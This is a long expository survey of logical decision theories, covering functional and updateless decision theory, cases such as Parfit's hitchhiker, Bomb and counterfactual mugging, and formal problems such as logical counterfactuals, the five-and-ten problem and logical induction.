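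An older case against EDT is the smoking lesion, a medical version of Newcomb's problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", arguing that the smoker already learns what she needs to know about the lesion from feeling her craving, so her choice adds no further evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence does not help in XOR blackmail, because the rule for sending the letter links the homeowner's payment to the absence of termites even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

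### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which CDT and EDT both do badly. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she would pay. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and dying is worth nothing.

Once she is in the city, a CDT agent sees no benefit in paying. An EDT agent agrees, because she already knows she has been saved, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. The driver can almost always tell that neither would pay, and so usually leaves them in the desert.

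An FDT agent in the city compares two outputs for the input "I am in the city". If the output is "pay", the driver takes her with probability 0.99, and she ends up with her life minus $1,000:

0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010.

If the output is "keep the money", the driver takes her only by mistake:

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

So she pays, even though she knows that she is in the city and that the driver can't take her back to the desert. The driver forecast this output, so when she supposes a different output, she also supposes a different forecast, and then she would probably never have reached the city. For much the same reason, a CDT agent still in the desert would sign a contract that forced her to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that an FDT agent doesn't need the contract.

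An FDT agent does not always stick to a promise or a threat, however. In another example, a blackmailer can cause the agent $1,000,000 of damage unless she pays $1,000, and targets only people who seem likely to pay. Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly targeting someone who would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of $900, less than the $1,000 payment, so the agent refuses. If the chance were 0.11%, refusing would cost an average of $1,100, so she would pay.

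### MacAskill's Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection uses a case he calls Bomb. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice, and put the bomb in Left only if the prediction was "Right". The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, the prediction was "Right" and the bomb is therefore in Left.

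According to MacAskill, under FDT you should take Left. If your function's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, so the box would have been empty and you would have saved $100. The output "Right" costs you $100 nearly every time, while you burn to death with the output "Left" in only one case in a trillion trillion. "Left" is therefore better unless burning to death is worse for you than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars.

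MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most utility. In Bomb, you know that Left means a painful death and Right means paying $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right, but FDT recommends Left, which by this principle is a certain and terrible loss for no gain.

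One commenter pointed out that the verdict depends on whether the simulated person saw the bomb, which the case doesn't specify. If they saw no bomb, the prediction was about what you do when Left looks empty. Your policy can then be to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, and if you find a bomb, the predictor must have made its rare mistake. FDT recommends Left only if the simulated person also saw the bomb.

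Abram Demski, who researches these theories, defended taking Left even then. He regards FDT as an umbrella term and UDT as its more concrete version, and he judges a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. Demski argued that complaining about the bomb is like taking a bet at those odds, losing, and deciding that it was a bad bet. Another commenter compared MacAskill's objection to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it. Others noted that the hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays, since by then she is certain that paying will only make her poorer.

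These analogies leave out that the person in front of the bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler has already placed the bet and the passengers are already in the air. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that turned it down, rejects this kind of defence for a similar reason in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Likewise, an empty Left box is not among the options in Bomb.

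Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The two sides disagree about when to evaluate a choice. Demski evaluates it from the point before the prediction, when the bomb was a remote possibility, while Schwarz evaluates it from the agent's actual situation.

### Whether FDT agents do better

The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents we compare. Among people who have already received a blackmailer's letter, those who follow CDT do better, because they pay a little and avoid ruin. If we compare whole lives, FDT agents may do better because they get fewer such letters. Even then, someone might set out to punish people who use FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, and claim only that FDT does best when the outcome depends on an agent's behaviour and not on how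 she reaches her decisions. They admit that they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

Schwarz also offers a case without such punishment. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no child", he would probably not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not live. So if he follows FDT, he has the child. A man in the same position who follows CDT stays childless and has a much better life.

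Schwarz points out that some of the behaviour that seems to favour FDT can also come from different preferences. Suppose the agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma cares as much about her twin's money as about her own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating gives the pair $2,000,000 and defecting gives them $1,001,000. If the twin defects, cooperating gives them $1,001,000 and defecting gives them $2,000. Cooperating is better in both cases, so a CDT agent with these preferences cooperates. Likewise, a CDT agent who is too proud to give in to threats refuses to pay blackmail. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise.

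### Academic opinion in 2026

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on FDT, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, in 2020. But recent academic work still concentrates on the older theories. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes EDT and CDT as the two most influential approaches and finds no consensus on which is right. Neal reports that Newcomb's problem also remains unsettled after 57 years of debate, and sides with CDT.

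Sjölander, a statistician, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and he cites *Cheating Death in Damascus* as an example. He measures a theory's performance by how well people would do on average if a whole population were made to follow it, perhaps through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one he proposes, in which each agent should choose the act that would give her the most utility according to her own model.

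An example of Neal's shows how much the choice of population can matter. He imagines embezzlers who face a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the twins. If they are paired at random, those who defect are $1,000 richer on average than those who cooperate. If each embezzler is instead paired with someone from her own group, and some groups cooperate much more than others, the cooperators may be richer on average. Neal recommends defecting in both cases, because nobody can choose which group she belongs to.

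Few academics seem to have adopted FDT. A critical blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), says that at most a handful of academic decision theorists accept it. This is an opponent's impression, not a survey result, but MacAskill also wrote that academic decision theorists do not take the theory seriously.

Another post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), argues that the two camps keep disagreeing because they are working on different projects. MacAskill had made a similar point. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, whereas much of the case for FDT concerns which procedure an agent should run. A causal theorist can therefore approve of the training but not the act in blackmail cases, as some do in Newcomb's problem. Demski replied that the best procedure ought to recommend the best acts. He argued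 that CDT agents who could choose a procedure for future problems like these would often choose FDT, while FDT agents would keep the one they have.

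## Preferences over whole worlds in updateless decision theory

The FDT formula includes a utility V for the outcome but, unlike Wei Dai's UDT, does not specify what an outcome is. Dai introduced UDT in the 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where an agent's utility function takes in complete records of how a list of computer programs run. The universe the agent lives in may be one of those programs.

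### World programs

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The output most directly affects programs that call S, meaning that they run S as one of their steps and use what it returns. If the AI cares how such a program runs, it can choose the output that makes the program run the way it prefers. The output also affects programs that call other code, if that code always gives the same output as S.

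Dai treats the physical universe as one more program. A world program is a computer program that describes a world, and it may contain or call the agent's decision procedure. Its execution history is the full record of what the program does, which makes that record a universe-history of the world.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the type of each part of Dai's algorithm. In slightly different notation, the main parts are:

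- a list of programs P₁, P₂, …
- for each program Pᵢ, a set Hᵢ of the execution histories it might have
- a utility function U, which assigns a number to every combination of histories h = (h₁, h₂, …), with one history for each program
- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, h) is the probability that the programs would run as in h if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

The utility function therefore has the signature

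U : H₁ × H₂ × … → ℝ

When the algorithm receives an input X, it works as follows:

1. It takes one possible output, Y, and uses M to find the probability of each combination of histories if the output is Y.
2. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the results: EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, h) × U(h).
3. It does the same for every other possible output.
4. It returns the output with the highest total.

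Dai acknowledged that two parts of this were unsolved. Nobody knew how M should assign probabilities to mathematical facts that the AI has not worked out, or how to translate people's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about how a program runs.

The AI may not know which program is its own universe. If the value it places on one program's history never depends on how the others run, its utility function splits into a weighted sum:

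U(h₁, h₂, …) = w₁u₁(h₁) + w₂u₂(h₂) + …

Here uᵢ is a utility function for the histories of a single program, and Dai treats the weights as probabilities. The signature also allows preferences that can't be written as a weighted sum of this kind. Suppose an AI cares only that civilization survives in at least one of two worlds. Saving the second world is then worth a great deal if the first is lost and nothing if the first is safe. A weighted sum would give it the same value in both cases.

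If we write one program for "fire" and another for "no fire", the tenant's preference for a working smoke alarm has exactly Dai's signature. An AI whose preferences have this signature can also care only about the end state of each program.

### Observations without updating

An AI that follows UDT never revises the weights it gives to worlds, but it still responds to what it observes. In Dai's example, someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a higher score for more accurate probabilities. For the first draw, the best answer is 1/2.

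Suppose the first ball is red. The AI's answer to the input "the first ball was red" affects its score only in the orders of drawing that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, so the best answer is 4/9. An AI that updated its beliefs would give the same answer. The updateless AI still gives weight to the orders that begin with a white ball, but they add the same amount to the score of every answer, so they don't affect which answer is best. The two methods can give different results only when the AI's answer to one observation also affects worlds in which it observes something else.

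### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's original algorithm chooses an output only for the input it has received. In 2010 he found a case in which this seemed to fail. A predictor copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options are worth $10, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer either and may choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A.

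Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside and compares whole policies. There are four in this case, and two of them earn the money: "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" and the reverse. Both copies search the policies in the same order, so they settle on the same one, and each then looks up its own number. As McAllister writes it, the formula is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) × U(h)

where f is a policy and M(f, h) is the probability that the programs run as in h if the algorithm follows f. The agent now chooses a policy instead of a single output, but U has the same signature as before.

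One reader thought the original algorithm could handle the copies if its mathematical intuition treated the inputs 1 and 2 differently. Another called this cheating, because the designer would have chosen the right answer in advance and hidden it in M. Stating the theory in terms of policies has since become standard. LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one whose policy does best across all world-histories, according to the agent's initial beliefs.

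*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) describes FDT in nearly the same way, as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that ends with the most utility. It argues that logical dependence becomes almost trivial to see once both the environment and the policies are written as programs. That seems right for small puzzles, but someone must first write the environment as a program. An early critic of Dai pointed out that two programs may both fit a description and yet lead to different decisions. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might call S itself or separate code that happens to give the same answers. In the second case, an agent that doesn't notice the match will take both boxes.

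### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case for choosing policies without updating is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to 19 March 2009, five months before Dai's post. Omega, a predictor who never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid on tails. She knew nothing of this in advance. Omega now tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100, and she will never meet Omega again.

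We can write this as two world programs, each with a weight of 1/2:

- **Tails world:** if S returns "pay" on the input "tails", subtract $100.
- **Heads world:** if Omega predicts that S would return "pay" on the input "tails", add $10,000.

| Policy on tails | Tails world | Heads world | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$100 | $10,000 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 | 0 |

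UDT therefore recommends paying. (Dai's own program swaps heads and tails and starts the AI with $100, so the totals are 5,050 and 100, but the gap is the same.) Omega's predictions don't need to be perfect for this to hold. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance that Omega predicts "pay" raises the average payoff by $50, so paying is better if it adds more than one percentage point.

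An agent who updated first would give the tails world a weight of 1 and the heads world a weight of 0. Paying would then be worth −$100, so she would refuse.

Nesov admitted that paying looks absurd once the coin has landed, because nothing good comes of it. One commenter answered that if Omega instead told the agent she had missed out on $10,000, she would wish she were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. Another replied that the coin has already landed and the game will not be repeated. The two commenters disagree about when to evaluate the choice, as Demski and Schwarz do over the bomb.

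The answer also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. A policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An agent who follows UDT keeps using this initial p even after Omega has appeared, so her decision depends partly on a predictor she now knows she hasn't met.

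### Making a world real

Proponents of LDT sometimes say that an agent's choice determines which world is real. In UDT this can have a fairly modest meaning. S is a fixed program, so it returns only one output for each input, and every world program that runs S has only one execution history. While S is deliberating, M assigns probability to several combinations of histories. If S returns "pay" and Omega's prediction is perfect, the combination "lose $100 in the tails world, gain $10,000 in the heads world" is the only one consistent with the code, and the combination in which both balances stay at zero was never going to happen.

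The agent's decision is therefore part of the calculation that determines how both programs run, including the one for a world where the coin landed the other way. She is not choosing which of several finished worlds to make real. As in FDT, she has to suppose something mathematically false to compare her options. Schwarz asks why she could not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses. That is an ordinary supposition, since some possible agents do refuse.

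The formula gives the heads world a weight of 1/2, but this doesn't settle whether that world exists in any sense. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* describes several ways to understand such weights. On one reading, the weight measures how real a world is. On another, every possible world is real, and the weight measures how much the agent cares about it. If there are infinitely many worlds, the weights cannot all be equal, because they would not add up to 1. It seems arbitrary for some worlds to be more real than others, but we are used to people caring about some things more than others for no further reason.

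We can't tell from the agent's behaviour which reading is correct. In a weighted sum, each world contributes its weight times its utility, so an agent who doubled a world's weight and halved the utilities in it would make the same choices. Dai argued on a mailing list in 2004 that however someone's beliefs about which worlds exist change, a suitable change in how much she cares about each world would keep her behaviour the same.

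On the caring reading, whether to pay in counterfactual mugging depends on the agent's preferences. If she gives the heads world a weight of w and the tails world 1 − w, paying gains 10,000w and costs 100(1 − w), so she pays if w is more than 1/101, or about 1%. An agent who cares only about the world she finds herself in will refuse, and her preferences don't seem inconsistent.

Hal Finney, in *relevance of the real measure* (2001), had already objected to treating weights as a matter of choice. Someone might know that outcome A is likely and B is unlikely, but bet on B because he cares only about what happens if B occurs. This is rational in a sense, but he will probably experience A and lose. Finney concluded that the weights belong to the theory that connects physics with experience, so nobody can choose them freely. *What does probability really mean*, a later forum post, also expresses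 reservations about probability as a "measure of caring", although its author thinks many people on LessWrong prefer that reading.

Finney's objection is strong when the agent is predicting what she will experience. But in counterfactual mugging she already knows that the coin landed tails, so she needs some other reason to count the heads world. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost every quantum branch, so she can't justify paying by pointing to a physical twin elsewhere who receives the money.

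Dai's first post offers a demanding answer to this. He suggests that a general decision theory should by default cover the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An AI would then have preferences over all of mathematics, perhaps as a utility function over combinations of sentences in set theory. Dai adds that an agent might care about mathematical structures directly, in which case they needn't exist physically.

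### The argument that decision theory needs metaphysics

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that supporters of FDT have stopped making such assumptions explicit. The post imagines a newly created AI that faces blackmail immediately, before it has had any chance to commit itself to a policy. The blackmailer is a near-perfect predictor who would not have made the threat without predicting that the AI would pay. FDT recommends refusing, but the AI is already being blackmailed. The post finds three broad ways to make sense of refusing:

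- Other branches of reality exist, and the AI's decision prevents blackmail there.
- There is only one reality, and refusing makes it the case that the threat never occurred.
- The AI is an abstract computation, and what that computation returns determines whether blackmail happens in the physical world.

The author finds something like these claims plausible, but thinks most people would reject them, and that disputes about whether FDT agents "win" hide the real disagreement. The author acknowledges that an agent could care about other realities without believing in them, but dismisses this as a formal trick, arguing that nobody really cares about things that don't seem real to them on some level. That is a claim about human psychology, and it doesn't rule out a designer giving an AI such a utility function.

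Some commenters denied that FDT needs any unusual metaphysics. One argued that a person with ordinary views about reality could refuse because refusing is part of the most successful strategy. Another compared FDT to probability theory, in which people talk about possible worlds without believing they exist, and pointed out that a CDT agent in a deterministic universe also considers acts it will never perform. The author replied that an FDT agent imagines making its own present situation impossible, which a CDT agent never does. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the FDT agent must believe what it imagines.

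Dai replied that his original post had stated its assumptions explicitly, and agreed that the presentation of FDT had played them down. He thinks ordinary updatelessness fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist. But he sees no comparable view for an agent that also refuses to update on mathematical facts, since it makes no sense to say that impossible worlds exist. For readers who want to avoid these questions, the author offers the approach in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, which gives the same recommendations by treating them as cooperation with one's past self.

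### Utility over computations

In Dai's scheme, every program on the list has an execution history, whether or not anything physical runs it. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2021, it matters which programs the universe runs. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions where an ordinary agent has one, and judges a policy by how well it does under the least favorable one. Its hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent a special place in it, and the theory derives from each hypothesis which computations are running. The agent tries to minimize a loss, which is utility with the sign reversed.

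Let Γ be the set of all ways of assigning outputs to programs. The loss function has the signature

L : {(y, α) : y ∈ α ⊆ Γ} → ℝ

Here y gives the actual output of every program, and α is the set of assignments that remain possible given the outputs of the programs that the universe runs. Suppose there are just two programs, that each can output 0 or 1, and that their actual outputs are 1 and 0. Then y is (1, 0), and α depends on what runs:

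| Programs that run | α |
|---|---|
| **Neither** | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| **Only the first** | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| **Both** | (1, 0) |

The more the universe computes, the smaller α becomes. Two universes made of different materials can have the same loss if they run the same computations.

The theory also imposes a monotonicity principle. If α is a subset of β, then L(y, α) can't be greater than L(y, β). In the table, the loss never rises as we move down a row, so running an extra program never makes things worse. But most people would prefer that nobody run a program that simulates a person in agony. A loss function that obeys the principle can't express that preference, only indifference or a preference for running the program. This is a serious restriction for a theory meant to represent human values, and a later variant, non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism, drops the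 principle.

### Utility over events

Dai and Kosoy both start from a complete description of either the histories of all programs or the outputs of all computations. Abram Demski rejects this starting point in his 2020 post "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions". The title refers to utility functions that take complete worlds as input. Demski's agent still assigns utilities, but to events, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "there is a chair in the room".

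One of his reasons concerns computation. Suppose history goes on forever, and an agent's utility is 1 if someone ever presses a certain button and 0 if no one does. A program that reads the history day by day can return 1 as soon as it finds a press. But it can never return 0, because however many days it has read without finding a press, one might come the next day. So no program can compute this utility function from the history in every case, although the preference is easy to understand. If utilities attach to events, the agent can assign 0 to "nobody ever presses the button" and reason about that event as a single item.

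The signature becomes

U : 𝓔 → ℝ

where 𝓔 is the set of events the agent can consider. This is close to Jeffrey's framework, and the agent averages utilities in the same way. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will eventually press the button, its present situation is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The agent can divide "someone presses the button" into "this week" and "later", and divide those further, without ever reaching a complete world.

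The constraint on the utilities is that they must be coherent with one another and with the agent's probabilities. Roughly, nobody should be able to offer the agent a series of bets that it would accept and be sure to lose overall. Demski connects this with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. An agent of this kind can revise the value it assigns to an event as it thinks further, even without new observations.

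Demski has also continued to work on updateless theories. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of UDT and ask when agents that maximize expected utility will keep their properties over time.

An agent with utilities over events can still care about whole histories. For example, "people stay in control throughout" is an event, and the agent can give it a high utility without assigning a utility to each history in which it happens.

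## The problem of logical counterfactuals

Every version of LDT compares what would happen if a decision procedure returned different outputs. But a deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input. If an agent's program returns "one box" on a given input, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. A world in which the same program returns "both boxes" on that input is logically impossible, yet the agent has to work out how much money she would get there.

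A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a mathematical fact, such as a function's output, were different. Such claims are harder to assess than "If it had rained yesterday, the grass would be wet", because we can describe a rainy yesterday without contradicting ourselves. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason this way when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. By the same standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars.

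Conditional probability does not help either. If an agent can work out that she will not perform an act, she gives the act a probability of 0. The probability of an outcome given that act is then 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the difficulty to the agent being part of the world. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and can look for the presses that lead to the best result. An agent inside the world has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about the world and only one act ever happens.

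### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the situation with two short programs:

- **Universe:** If the agent takes the $5, pay it $5. If the agent takes the $10, pay it $10.
- **Agent:** Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. On finding one, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

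The agent has the code of both programs, including its own. It seems the agent should never find such a proof, and so should take the $10. But if it searches long enough, it always finds one and takes the $5.

This happens because of what "if" means in mathematical logic. "If p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is automatically true whenever p is false. "If 2 + 2 = 5, then Paris is in Japan" is true in this sense. Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". We can reason as follows:

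1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds the proof, which makes the $5 look better, and takes the $5.
3. The universe pays it $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is also true, because its "if" part is false.
5. P is therefore true.

These steps show that P is true if it is provable, but they do not show that it is provable. By Löb's theorem (1955), if a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent has both programs, so it can go through the five steps itself. It can therefore prove P, and it takes the $5.

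A reliable system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because we might expect it to be able to do so for every statement. The usual argument uses a statement L, defined as "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove that P is true if P is provable. The system can then reason as follows. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, and these two results together give a proof of P. By the assumption, P is then true. The system has now proved that if L is provable, then P. This statement is L itself, so the system has proved L. It can therefore also prove that L is provable, and P follows.

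Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious, although every step in it is valid and P is true. The agent mistakenly reads "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10. The statement is true only because the agent does not take the $10. Further thought does not correct the mistake, and neither does experience, since the agent never takes the $10.

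People seem to avoid this problem. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think that she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. This prediction is odd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent can be just as sure that it will take the $5, and have similarly odd beliefs about what would happen if it took the $10.

### Searching for proofs in a fixed order

The agent in this example is biased, since it takes the $10 only when it finds no proof. We could instead have it search for any proof of what both acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever act comes out better. It then takes the $10, because there are very short proofs that taking either bill yields its face value. But if we replace the universe with a more complicated program that does the same thing, these proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a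 spurious one first.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version of UDT with a safer order. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that some policy leads to that outcome, and returns the first policy for which there is one. If there is none, it moves on to the next outcome. In the five-and-ten problem it begins with the outcome of getting $10:

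1. It looks for a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $10". The universe pays only $5 for that act, so a proof of this would also yield a proof that the agent does not take the $5. But on finding it, the agent would take the $5, and the system could prove that too by following the agent's program. If the system is consistent, then, there is no such proof.
2. It looks for a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $10". This follows from the universe's program, so the agent takes the $10.

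The earlier agent took the $5 because of a proof about taking the $10. This agent acts only on a proof about the policy it then follows, so the "if" part of the proof is true and the agent gets the outcome it proved.

The method requires the agent to know when no proof exists, which no computer program can determine in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy rather than write a practical program. A more serious limitation is that the agent needs a proof of a definite outcome. If the result depends on a coin toss, there may be no definite outcome to prove.

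The method can also fail when it evaluates a program simpler than itself. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and that High scores 3, Medium scores 2 and Low scores 1. Because the program provably never returns "Medium", any statement follows from supposing that it does, including that it would score 3. The method may then identify Medium as the best policy. It is also unclear what it means to ask what would happen if this program chose High. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

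Even correct proofs can lead to a poor result. In another of their examples, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The person knows the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply, so the agent gets $1 and the person gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

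### Uncertainty and exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that keeping an agent uncertain of its own act does not solve the problem. A real machine can always malfunction, so every act has some probability, but this guarantees only that the agent has expectations about each act, not that they are sensible. For example, an agent might almost always take the left path, and take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning and will do other harmful things, so going right looks bad even if the right path is better. In a similar example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent performs the best act only after a cosmic ray strikes and, given that act, would pay a large sum to have someone reset it.

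A more promising remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. It then learns by experience that taking the $10 bill yields $10. This works less well when someone else can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the candidate steals once, on a random impulse, the interviewer may not have foreseen it, and the candidate gains from the theft. If the candidate normally steals, the interviewer sees this and hires somebody else. Random trials therefore don't show the candidate what would happen if it stole as a matter of habit.

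### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent with limited computing power is often uncertain about mathematics. If nobody has calculated some remote digit of pi, it seems reasonable to assign a 10% probability to its being a 7, even though the digit isn't random. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities as it calculates.

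*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction by comparing it to a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If an algorithm gives the statement a probability of 50%, traders can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a program always returns even numbers, but the market keeps giving a substantial probability to odd ones. A trader who noticed the pattern could make money indefinitely, so a logical inductor has to learn it.

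An agent that uses a logical inductor can be unsure what its own program will return while it is still deciding. Each act then has a probability above 0, and the agent can calculate its expected payoff given each one. If it occasionally tries a random act over a long series of five-and-ten problems, it converges on taking the $10 almost every time.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two problems that this leaves unsolved. In the first, the agent gets a large reward whenever a predictor expects it to take the $5. It still converges on taking the $10 and misses the reward, for the same reason that random thefts mislead the candidate. The second is counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact instead of a coin. The agent has worked out whether a statement is true, but the predictor has not. If the statement is true, the agent gets a large reward, but only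 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the statement been false. Once the agent knows that the statement is false, taking the $5 only costs it money.

### The mugging with a digit of pi

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* credits Wei Dai with a version in which the parity of the millionth digit of pi replaces the coin flip. Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even, which corresponds to tails. The agent must choose a decision procedure now, while she cannot calculate the digit, but she will be able to calculate it by the time Omega asks.

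If she now thinks odd and even are equally likely, the calculation is the same as for a fair coin, so she should choose a procedure that still pays when it can prove that the digit is even. An agent with this procedure is called logically updateless because it does not update on the mathematical facts it works out, just as an ordinary updateless agent does not update on what it observes.

It is hard to say how far this should go. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an agent to whom the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse to pay, but a less powerful agent writing that agent's program would want it to pay. The post suggests that an agent should inherit a "logical prior", a set of initial probabilities for mathematical statements, from makers who could not calculate the digit, but should still calculate the digit if offered a straightforward bet. A commenter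 on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether one should also pay if Omega replaces the digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with 0. With an inherited prior, the answer depends on how much arithmetic the makers happened to know.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a practical compromise. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy for using the results of a longer run. Before it knows the digit, it can adopt the policy of paying Omega if the digit is even, but backing the longer run's result in an ordinary bet. The first run must be long enough for the agent to learn what it needs to choose a sensible policy, but short enough that it doesn't yet know the digit. The post expresses doubt that this approach offers the insight that a real solution would.

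Another approach is to adopt a formal theory of what an agent would have achieved with a different strategy and trust its theorems over intuition. According to the discussion of *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, this solves the five-and-ten problem "by decree", because an agent that thinks the $10 would be worse is right by definition. This approach does not help with the digit of pi, since paying Omega gains nothing in the real mathematical universe.

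Martín Soto, who has worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, explains why a digit is harder to handle than a coin. To find out what an agent would do if a coin landed tails, Omega can run the agent's program and feed it a false report of tails, which the program cannot check. Omega can also tell the program that an odd digit is even, but the program may calculate the digit and conclude that it is in a simulation. Omega would have to falsify that calculation too, and there is no principled way to identify which parts of a program count as calculating the digit. Soto thinks a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness is unlikely to exist, and he does not expect superintelligent AI to be updateless automatically.

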